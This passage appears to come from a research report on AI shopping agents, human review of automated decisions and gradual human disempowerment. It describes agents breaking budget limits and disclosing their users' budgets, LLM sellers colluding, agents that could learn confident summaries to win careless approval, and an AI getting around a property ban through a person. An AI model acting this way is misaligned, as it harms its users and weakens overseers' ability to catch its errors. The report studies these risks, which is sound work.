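| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | baseline |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
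| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |

Weaker agents cost their users money both as buyers and as sellers, but much more as sellers. Zhu and colleagues describe the last three changes as lost earnings, which understates the effect on profit. If a product costs the seller 80% of the baseline price, selling it for 14.1% less cuts the profit by about 70%. The average price paid in the baseline was over $1.4 million, so expensive homes dominate the last column, and the average discounts are probably a better guide to ordinary shopping.

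Some agents broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and sold below cost in 7.9%. The newer models did this less often, but none of the nine avoided it completely. Other negotiations went on until the 30-round limit because the buyer's agent kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named a final one. The offers had stopped getting closer, but the agent did not end the negotiation.

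A large budget could also work against the buyer. Agents with larger budgets got smaller discounts, and the highest and lowest average discounts differed by almost nine percentage points. Part of this difference would arise anyway, because a buyer with a very low budget can't accept a small discount. But some agents with high budgets paid more than the retail price, often after the seller asked for the budget, the buyer's agent revealed it and the seller raised the price to match.

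These LLMs date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers deliberately did little to improve the instructions. Newer agents may make fewer of these mistakes, but the side with the weaker agent would still be at a disadvantage, because that disadvantage depends on the difference between the two agents.

### Did people notice?

In Project Deal, AI agents bargained over people's real possessions. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees, each with a budget of $100, told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell and how they wanted it to negotiate. Their agents then bargained for a week on the company's messaging system, and nobody approved the deals or gave the agents further instructions. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

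Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time, without exchanging any goods. In two of them, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 as an agent instead of the more capable Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus made about two more deals there on average. Across all four versions, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large for items that averaged about $20. In one case, the same broken bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

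The participants seemed not to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

That last result is weaker evidence than it seems. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant. Some people may have recognised the better results, but too few took part to tell. The fairness ratings are more informative, and they make sense because someone who sells a bike for $38 doesn't see that another agent would have got $65.

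The participants were volunteers from a company that makes AI agents, trading with colleagues, and Anthropic was testing its own models. Agents might do worse among strangers trying to exploit them. But the experiment randomly assigned the two models in the mixed markets and used goods that people wanted to sell, so it is more convincing than a simulation with invented shoppers.

### When platforms and sellers learn to exploit an agent

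In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated what might happen if online marketplaces and sellers adapted to shopping agents. In vertical tacit collusion, a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the same weaknesses in an agent. For example, the platform may discover that it earns more by ranking the highest-paying sellers first, while the sellers discover which wording gets their products chosen. The platform doesn't compete with its sellers, so neither side is tempted to undercut the other, as sellers in a price-fixing scheme are.

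The simulation had one platform, six sellers and a shopping agent. The platform and sellers used Q-learning, the trial-and-error method from the pricing experiments. The shopping agent was a formula, not an LLM. It scored each product on quality and price, added bonuses for features such as a high position, a badge or persuasive wording, and was more likely to choose products with higher scores.

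Affonso measured consumer surplus, the quality of the chosen product minus its price. It was 0.303 when the platform ranked products by quality and the sellers didn't try to manipulate the agent. When the platform and the sellers both learned to increase their profits, it fell to 0.191, a loss of 37.1%. Surplus fell in all 100 runs.

How the platform ranked products mattered most. If it continued to rank by quality, the sellers' learning raised consumer surplus by 9.6%, because better sellers could afford to promote their products more. The learning also helped consumers when bids had a weight of up to 67% in the ranking. But if the platform ranked only by bids, consumer surplus fell by 69%.

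Merely removing the agent's biases would leave consumers worse off than they are with the exploited agent. The agent gives quality and price so little weight that, without any bonuses, it would be only about 6% more likely to choose the best product than the worst. By the paper's formulas, consumer surplus would then be about 0.14. In the fair market, the biases help consumers because the best product is at the top. The 37.1% loss therefore measures the effect of taking a helpful ranking away from an agent that depends on it, not the difference between a biased agent and one that judges products well.

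Affonso also argues that the platform and sellers do more harm together than separately. With passive sellers, the platform's learning reduced consumer surplus by 27.0%. Sellers' learning raised it by 9.6%, so the two effects would add up to a 17.4% loss, less than half the 37.1% loss in the simulation when both learned. But the passive sellers never bid, and the platform earns money only from the winning seller's bid. According to the formulas, the platform would earn nothing whatever it did. It's therefore hard to see how it could learn to harm consumers for profit, which makes the comparison less informative.

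It is also unclear whether current agents have the main weakness in the simulation, a preference for products near the top of a list. Affonso based the position bonus partly on a test in which LLMs chose products from the top half of a list 77% of the time. Bansal and colleagues listed three identical businesses in different orders and found almost no such preference in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tests used different tasks, so both results could be right. A platform could test for the preference in its own market by shuffling the same products and checking whether agents' choices change.

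### Claims and appeals in health insurance

A similar contest could develop in health insurance if both sides automated their paperwork. An insurer's software might refuse a claim, and a patient's or hospital's software might write an appeal. If an appeal takes several hours, many patients with a good case may give up. Software that drafts one in a few minutes could help them, especially if they are ill or find official letters difficult.

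The share of successful appeals wouldn't show how often the insurer was wrong. Suppose it refuses 1,000 claims, ten patients appeal and five win. Half the appeals succeeded, but they overturned only 0.5% of the refusals. The insurer doesn't learn whether the other 990 refusals were right, just as a lender doesn't learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The share of wrong refusals could therefore be anywhere from 0.5% to 99.5%.

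Cheaper appeals could reduce the problem by revealing more mistakes. If the insurer retrained its software on the successful appeals, the software might refuse fewer valid claims. But if the insurer trained it to save money, the software might learn to refuse people who rarely appeal. Or the insurer could automate its answers to the extra appeals too, and both sides would spend more to reach the same result. To tell these outcomes apart, a regulator would need the number of claims, refusals and appeals over several years, the share of refusals reversed, and what each side spent. It would also need an independent review of a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

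### Sharing the gains

A deal at a bad price can still be better than no deal. Suppose the owner of the broken bike would accept any price above $30 and the buyer would pay up to $80. The sale creates $50 of benefit whatever the price. At $38, the seller gets $8 of it and the buyer gets $42. At $65, the seller gets $35 and the buyer gets $15. An agent that finds a buyer for something that would otherwise go unsold can help both people, even if it bargains badly.

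Agents may also help people who dislike haggling. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for people's asking prices. Someone who asked their agent to be nice could expect to do about as well as someone who told it to start with a low offer. In the survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for a similar service. But the experiment didn't include a market where people bargained for themselves, so it can't show whether the agents got them better deals.

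The first-offer advantage may be the easiest problem to fix. A marketplace could collect offers for a minute and give them all to the customer's agent at once, in random order. This would remove the reward for replying in a fraction of a second and give slower businesses a chance to compete on price.

Spending limits are also more reliable if the payment system enforces them. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found in an experiment with LLM sellers that a written instruction not to collude had no reliable effect, while rules with enforced penalties reduced severe collusion from 50% to 5.6% of runs. A payment limit is simpler to enforce, because the card network can decline any purchase above it. This would prevent the budget violations that Zhu and colleagues found, but it wouldn't stop an agent from paying $900 for something available for $700. Users could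 reduce that risk by giving the agent a target price and keeping their full budget private.

Asking a person to approve a purchase before payment catches some mistakes but not others. One participant in Project Deal ended up with a snowboard identical to one he already owned, which he would probably have noticed on an approval screen. But a screen that lists only the item and its price doesn't show whether another seller offered a better price, or whether a better agent would have found one. If it also showed the best rejected offers and the sellers the agent hadn't contacted, the person could also judge whether the agent had got a good deal.

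## Does a human reviewer restore human judgement?

Human review helps only if the reviewer can recognise a bad decision and do something about it. This applies to someone using an approval screen, a recruiter confirming a shortlist, or a doctor signing an insurer's refusal. Reviewers need enough time for each case, information that doesn't come from the system itself, enough knowledge of the subject to spot a mistake, and the authority to reverse the decision.

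Finally, reviewers need a real alternative to agreeing. Suppose a caseworker may reject the software's answer, but doing so means spending two hours on a case that her employer expects her to close in five minutes. She will usually accept the answer. Zhu and Cai (2026) similarly warn in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

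### Eighty hours of reading

Time is the easiest of these requirements to measure. The average position in the pymetrics hiring data received 2,404 applications. At two minutes each, reading them all would take:

2,404 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 80 hours

At two minutes per application, reviewing the applications for one position would take one recruiter two full working weeks. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that people can't feasibly review every application, but this is partly a question of cost. The average employer in the data had about 11 positions over four years, so reviewing every application would have taken roughly 900 hours, or less than six weeks of one person's time a year. Most of these employers had annual revenues of at least $5 billion.

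A recruiter could save time by checking only a sample of the rejections. The software turned down about 1,005 applicants for an average position, and reading 100 of those applications would take a little over three hours. If 5% of the rejections were mistakes, the sample would contain about five of them. Those might reveal a problem with the software, but checking the sample wouldn't help the other 45 or so people the software had wrongly rejected.

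A recruiter who sees only the software's game-based score can't tell whether someone would do the job well, even with more time. She would need a CV, a work test or a conversation.

### Why people defer to software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A related problem is anchoring, in which the first answer people see influences their own. A recruiter who sees a score of 45 out of 100 before she opens a CV may judge the CV more harshly, even if she doesn't particularly trust the software. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

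Experience doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that as a system takes over more of the work, its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on, and so is least prepared to step in when the system fails. She called this an irony of automation.

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 decisions a day. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, she sees about five mistakes a day and stays in practice. If it is wrong 0.1% of the time, she sees one every two weeks and may well miss it. The better software is still safer overall. Even if she caught 80% of the first system's mistakes and none of the second's, 1% of decisions would be wrong with the first and 0.1% with the second. But in that case her review would add nothing to the second system, so her employer shouldn't count it as a safeguard.

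Some evidence comes from recruitment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes an earlier study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters with higher-quality AI.

### Experiments with biased recommendations

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people respond to biased hiring advice. They recruited 575 participants online and got usable data from 528. In each round, a participant had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. Two of the candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

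The participants first chose without any advice, then with simulated AI recommendations. The table shows the estimated probability that they picked more White candidates.

| AI's recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One White and one non-White candidate | 49% | 54% |
| Both White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Both non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

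When the bias was more moderate, at levels based on tests of real LLMs, participants favoured White candidates about as often as the software did. Strongly biased recommendations influenced even people who rated them as poor.

This experiment is good evidence that a reviewer can pass on a system's bias without sharing it, but weaker evidence that people accept bad advice. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI was a reasonable way to break a tie. Each participant saw only three rounds of recommendations, too few to reveal a pattern. The software never recommended the unqualified candidate, so the experiment didn't test whether participants would overrule an obvious mistake. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience.

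*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* reports an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some participants had no AI, while others had either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had and warned them that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate.

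The warning made no measurable difference, as participants followed both kinds of AI equally often. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, while the generic AI led them to favour men.

Yet the professionals didn't follow either AI closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Participants earned money according to how well their chosen applicants performed, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a system's advice, rather than automation bias.

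The two experiments' results may differ because the professionals were comparing applicants with visibly different education, income and interview scores, which gave them other reasons for their choices. In both experiments, though, the reviewers didn't correct the software's bias. The professionals interviewed afterwards wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

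### When recruiters improved the result

Human review sometimes helps. Kaya and Bogers studied 58,765 recruitment tasks at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the list before searching the database themselves, or skip the list and just search. They couldn't see candidates' names, photos or gender.

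The researchers compared women's and men's chances of being contacted. A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and 0.7 means a woman's chance was 70% of a man's.

| Who chose the candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Software alone, if recruiters had contacted its top recommendations automatically | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who ignored the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched | 0.85 |

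The recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on the industry or how difficult the vacancy seemed. The difference between 0.81 and 0.85 could therefore come from the vacancies rather than the list. (The paper gives this difference as 0.063, but its averages differ by 0.041.) Comparing the recruiters with the software is more reliable, because the vacancies are the same. Where recruiters used the list, the software's top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71, and the recruiters raised it to 0.85.

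These recruiters had most of what effective review requires. They looked at an average of 106 CVs per vacancy and contacted about 23 people. Their own searches gave them candidates the software hadn't recommended, and they could ignore its list, which they did for 37% of vacancies. The candidates they found by searching after seeing the list had the best ratio, 0.88.

However, a better gender balance doesn't prove that the recruiters chose better candidates. The ratio compares women and men across the whole database, not only those suited to each vacancy, and Jobindex doesn't know whom the employers hired.

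### Does oversight make people worse at oversight?

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising an AI agent wears down the attention and skill that supervision requires. An agent may take dozens of steps and repeatedly ask for permission, until the user tires of reading the requests and approves them automatically. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work, and so becomes less able to spot a bad plan.

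Reviewers' approvals could create a retraining loop if a developer treats them as evidence that the agent did well. Suppose an alert reviewer approves 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, while a tired reviewer approves 95% of good plans and 80% of bad ones. The gap between the two approval rates shrinks from 70 percentage points to 15. If a confident summary raises the tired reviewer's approval rate for bad plans by 17 points, the reviewer will approve bad plans with such summaries more often than good plans without them. Training on these approvals would teach the agent to write confident summaries, which could make the next reviewer even less careful.

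The evidence for each step is uneven:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People stop reading requests closely | Users' own accounts and early studies of programmers who supervise coding agents |
| Their skills decline | Studies of sustained AI use, mostly on tasks other than reviewing agents |
| Careless approvals weaken the training data | Inferred from the way developers train and evaluate AI systems |
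| Retrained agents encourage more careless approval | Inferred, partly from studies in which users preferred AI models that agreed with them |

Mitchell and colleagues call the full loop "potential". The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured its gain. A developer could weaken the loop by checking a sample of approvals before training on them.

The Jobindex data are one of the few records of the same review process over a long period, and they don't show a decline. When recruiters used the recommendations, the gender balance of the people they contacted improved over the 27 months. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters learned the software's strengths and weaknesses. But the software's top recommendations also became more balanced. Jobindex never retrained the software, so changes in the CV database may explain part of the improvement. The recruiters also kept searching for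 candidates themselves, which may have kept them in practice.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, removed much of the human review from decisions about welfare debts. The government paid benefits according to how much a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied it with annual earnings. Previously, when the two sets of figures didn't match, officers obtained payslips or other records before deciding whether someone owed money. Under Robodebt, the government asked recipients to explain the difference. If they didn't provide records, the software could spread their annual earnings evenly over the year.

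Averaging annual earnings over 26 fortnights works for someone with a steady income, but many people on benefits don't have one. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports that she earned nothing while on benefits. Her annual earnings of $26,000 average out to $1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $13,000 over the 13 fortnights when she claimed benefits.

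An officer with her payslips would have seen the mistake at once, but one who saw only the averaged figures might have approved the debt. Adding a person to approve each letter therefore wouldn't have fixed the scheme alone. The scheme relied on recipients to find the missing information, sometimes years after they had left the job.

In 2019, the Australian government conceded in court that a debt calculated under its Robodebt scheme was not valid, and later repaid people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. Robodebt wasn't a closed loop, because the debts didn't change the calculation. Collecting more debts therefore did nothing to correct the error.

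### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The American health insurer Cigna kept doctors in the process, but judging by its records, they had almost no time to review claims. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), which compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular conditions. If a claim doesn't match, one of the company's doctors signs the refusal.

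According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, refused 121,000 claims in two months. A former Cigna doctor said that "we literally click and submit" and that submitting 50 refusals took about ten seconds.

One of Dopke's refusals was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer finally read his medical record and found the test necessary, and Cigna then paid.

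The cost of a proper review helps explain the system. Former executives said that a conventional refusal, with a nurse and a doctor checking the claim, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, less than a conventional review could cost. Cigna added the test. In another document, it estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal.

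Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said PxDx speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as a simple process for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. The company also points out that the review takes place after treatment, so a refusal doesn't deny anyone care. When patients sued, Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

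The records are strong evidence that the doctors' signatures added little judgement, because nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. ProPublica reports that Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the figures. The records don't show how many refusals were wrong, or how many other claims PxDx approved. Cigna is right that refusing to pay for a completed test is different from refusing care, though the patient may still get the bill.

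### Checking the reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues list many methods employers could try to make reviewers more effective, including asking reviewers to judge a case before seeing the system's output, planting mistakes for them to catch, rotating staff, and tracking how often reviewers disagree with the system. The list draws on earlier research, but Mitchell and colleagues didn't test the methods, and none of the hiring studies described here directly tested any of these four.

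A reviewer could record their own decision before seeing the software's. This should keep the software's decision from influencing theirs, and it would show how often the two decisions differ. But it would require a full review of each case, so an employer with thousands of applications might do it only for a random sample. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance.

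The Jobindex recruiters did well with the opposite order, looking at the software's list before searching. But the company didn't assign the order at random, so this doesn't show that judging first is a mistake. Wilson and colleagues randomly assigned participants to take a test of their unconscious associations between race and status either before or after screening candidates. Those who took it first tended to choose candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about 13% more often. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the benefit is uncertain.

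An employer can test a reviewer by adding cases with known errors and counting how many the reviewer catches. This directly measures whether the person is paying attention, but it takes a fairly large number of cases. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. If they catch 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53–67%. The test also covers only the kinds of mistakes the employer thought to plant, so a Robodebt officer might have caught every planted typing error and still approved the averaged incomes.

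Rotating reviewers between tasks, or having them handle some cases without AI, could reduce fatigue and keep their skills in use. Employers could test this by randomly assigning reviewers to different schedules and comparing how many planted mistakes each group catches after several months.

**Measuring overrides.** The number of times a reviewer overrules the software says little about whether they are doing a good job. Suppose the software makes 1,000 decisions and 50 are wrong. Two reviewers each overrule it 50 times:

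| | Errors corrected | Correct decisions reversed | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Second reviewer | 5 | 45 | 90 |

The first reviewer cuts the errors by more than half, while the second makes the results worse than if the software had decided alone. An employer can tell them apart only by finding out which decisions were right, for example by having an independent expert examine a random sample of the cases each reviewer approved and overruled.

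Performance measures can also change how people review. Cigna's monthly scorecards showed doctors how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which gave them a reason to work quickly. A target for overrides could be just as harmful, because a reviewer could meet it by reversing good decisions. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use such records for workplace surveillance. Reviewers may be more willing to be tested with planted mistakes if a poor result leads to a break or more training rather than a penalty.

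## Do people lose control as automated loops spread?

People can lose control over automated decisions in three ways. They may be unable to understand or contest a decision about them, to avoid the system by going elsewhere, or to steer the institution that uses it, even together with others.

People can lose one kind of control and keep others. A borrower who can't find out why a bank's software rejected her may still get a loan from another bank. Someone who depends on a welfare agency can't switch to another one, but may be able to appeal, and can vote for a party that promises to change the rules.

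### Testing for each loss

To test whether people can contest decisions, an auditor could take a random sample, have independent experts identify the wrong ones, and count how many the people affected got corrected. Even where the law gives people a right to contest decisions, the number may be small. Suppose 100 people receive wrong decisions. Forty get an explanation that lets them spot the mistake, a quarter of those appeal, and 60% of the appeals succeed:

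100 × 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.60 = 6 corrected decisions

Most appeals succeed, but 94 of the 100 mistakes remain uncorrected. The auditor should also record how long each correction took, because a benefit payment that arrives a year late doesn't help the recipient pay rent on time.

A researcher could test whether people can leave a system by following those it rejected and counting how many get the same thing, at a cost they can afford, from someone who doesn't use it. In the extreme case, called systemic rejection, nobody accepts them. Counting the alternatives isn't enough. A town may have ten landlords, but if the only one with a vacancy uses the same software as a renter's current landlord, she has nowhere else to go.

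Whether people can steer an institution is harder to test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, describes this kind of influence as a practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the arrangements that govern AI. A city council could test it by requiring that its housing software give priority to families with children, then checking whether the next 1,000 allocations change. It could also run the housing office without the software for a week. If the staff can no longer do the work, the council can't switch the software off in practice, even if it has the legal power to do so.

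*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human influence on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). A low score describes only one moment. Disempowerment is permanent only if people also have no realistic way to ever regain their influence. The scale also doesn't show how influence is distributed, so a society where a few people make all the important decisions could score the same as one where everybody has a small say.

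### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the core claims from an earlier version of the paper and agrees with them.

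The argument starts from the claim that large institutions broadly serve people, though not automatically. People influence them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people's labor and thinking, so they can't neglect people entirely. Kulveit and colleagues believe this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an institution without it. Mowshowitz points out that even dictators have had to keep their people alive and able to work and fight.

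AI could make governments and companies less dependent on workers. Suppose a government collects $80 billion a year from taxes on wages and $20 billion from taxes on company profits. A strike that stopped all wages for a month would cost it about $6.7 billion in wage taxes. If AI took over most jobs, and wage taxes fell to $10 billion while profit taxes rose to $90 billion, the same strike would cost it only about $0.8 billion in wage taxes. Companies would also lose less because they would need the strikers less, so the government would have less reason to listen to the strikers. Mowshowitz doubts that taxes matter this much. He thinks people's main protection is their ability to stop work or rebel, which he also expects AI to weaken.

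The next premise is that competition rewards organisations that replace people. Suppose two insurers start at the same size. One automates most of its decisions and grows by 15% a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 10%. After 20 years, the automated insurer is about 2.4 times as large as its rival, but the rival has still grown to almost seven times its original size. A cost advantage alone therefore doesn't force everyone to automate. The pressure to automate is much stronger if the market is too small for both companies, or if investors abandon the slower one.

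Finally, losses in one area can cause losses in another. A company that gains from replacing workers can spend some of its profits on lobbying and advertising in favour of further automation. If it succeeds, it makes more money and has more to spend.

This is a closed loop, so its effect depends on the loop gain. Suppose that for every point of influence people lose over the economy, they lose 0.6 points over the state, and for every point they lose over the state, they lose another 0.5 over the economy. The gain is 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. An initial loss of 10 points over the economy then grows to 10 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or about 14 points, and stops. If the two figures were 1.5 and 0.8, the gain would be 1.2 and the loss would keep growing until something outside the loop stopped it. Losses that reinforce each other would therefore take away nearly all of people's influence only if the gain were above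 1 or the original pressure to replace people continued. None of the research described here has measured this gain.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could eventually be unable to secure even the resources they need to survive. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a more specific way people could lose control. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills to make those decisions, as can happen to reviewers, and can no longer challenge the results.

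### Why aligned AI might not be enough

Researchers call an AI system aligned if it does what its developer or user intends. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each system separately wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, because the harm comes from the combined effect of many users' choices.

The two booksellers on Amazon are a simple example. Each pricing program did what its owner had set it to do, and the price still rose out of control. The same thing could happen with far more capable systems. A company's owner might ask an AI system how to cut costs, and the system might correctly recommend replacing half the staff. If thousands of companies follow similar advice, workers lose much of their bargaining power, although nobody asked for that. An owner who refuses the advice may lose customers to one who accepts it.

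It also matters whose intentions the system serves. Software that faithfully carries out a ministry's wishes may not help citizens who disagree with the ministry. Mowshowitz stresses that the argument doesn't require AI systems to disobey, rebel or conspire against people.

### Would ownership keep people in control?

According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper by assuming that people will own all AI systems and therefore control them. If so, people would still receive the profits and could spend them as they wished and vote for governments that taxed and regulated the systems.

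Mowshowitz replies that owners will lose control of systems they still own. He expects competition to favour owners who let their systems act alone, because approving every decision is slower. The shopkeeper who gives her repricing software a profit target and checks the accounts once a month is a mild example. She owns the software and can turn it off, but she doesn't choose the prices.

Her case also shows a weakness in the reply. She can give up control over individual prices and still control the business, as long as she can change the target. Mowshowitz has to show that owners would also lose this power, or that using it would be so damaging that they never would.

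Ownership is a weaker protection for people who own very little. If a few shareholders controlled most AI systems, humans as a group would keep control, but most individuals might not. Voting could help the rest only if governments still had a reason to respect votes, and whether they would is disputed.

### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes the problem worse. He expects people to notice what is happening, form movements and fight over it. Such resistance can slow or reverse a trend. In the example with a gain of 1.2, a political reaction that restored a third of each new loss would lower the gain to 0.8, and successive losses would shrink toward zero.

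People may also react to AI before it has done much harm. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If enough people believe that AI will make them powerless, they may try to stop it even if the belief is wrong. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruptions may come from these reactions as well as from advanced AI itself, and that AI may spread at different speeds under different political systems.

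Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly asks whether people couldn't deal with the problems as they emerge.

Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance but think it will weaken as companies gain influence over public opinion and governments. Their proposed remedies include taxing revenue from AI, requiring human oversight of important decisions and measuring how much influence people have lost. Mowshowitz supports the tax but doubts that the other measures would survive competition. An AI system could get around a ban on owning property by acting through a person who lends it their name. A human overseer who kept slowing the system down might be replaced. He also argues that limiting the use of AI everywhere would be harder than pausing its development, because so many people and organisations would have to cooperate.

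How well people can respond depends partly on how much time they have. Mowshowitz cites a summary by Benjamin Todd that suggests gradual disempowerment might take 5–10 years. The Australian government took about four years to concede in court that a debt calculated under Robodebt was invalid, even though Robodebt was a single scheme with an identifiable error. An equally slow response to an economy-wide problem could come too late.

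### Can delegation give people more control?

Someone who delegates a task may get more of what they want. Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so aligned AI could increase their effective control over events by making better decisions for them. It also warns that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes losing a skill from losing power. A sailor who uses GPS may forget how to navigate by the stars, but can still go where she wants. A person who delegates a decision loses power if the result no longer reflects their values, or if they lose a skill they need for judging the result.

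This distinction makes the disagreement easier to test. If a city delegates its bus timetable to software and the buses improve, residents have gained from delegation as long as they can still get the priorities changed. If nobody can change the priorities any more, residents are better off for now but have lost control over the timetable.

Davidson's objection also depends on successful alignment. The argument for gradual disempowerment has further preconditions that may fail. AI would have to become cheaper or better than people at most of the work that gives them influence, including physical work. Customers would also have to not care too much about dealing with a person, and governments would have to fail to agree on effective limits. Davidson doesn't dismiss gradual disempowerment, but guesses that it is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe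 caused by misaligned AI.

### Evidence from conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues looked for a more personal form of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two worked on the gradual disempowerment paper.

The researchers call someone situationally disempowered to the extent that the person holds false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. Conversations rarely reveal what a person truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One example is an AI confirming a user's belief that secret agents are following them. Another is a user who repeatedly asks what to write to a partner and sends the answers word for word.

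Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe and looked for signs that the potential harm had happened, such as a user's regret.

| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Severe potential for distorted value judgements | 0.01–0.076% |
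| Severe potential for distorted actions | 0.01–0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their values | 0.018% |

The researchers found no signs that users had actually adopted value judgements that weren't their own. The risk varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use.

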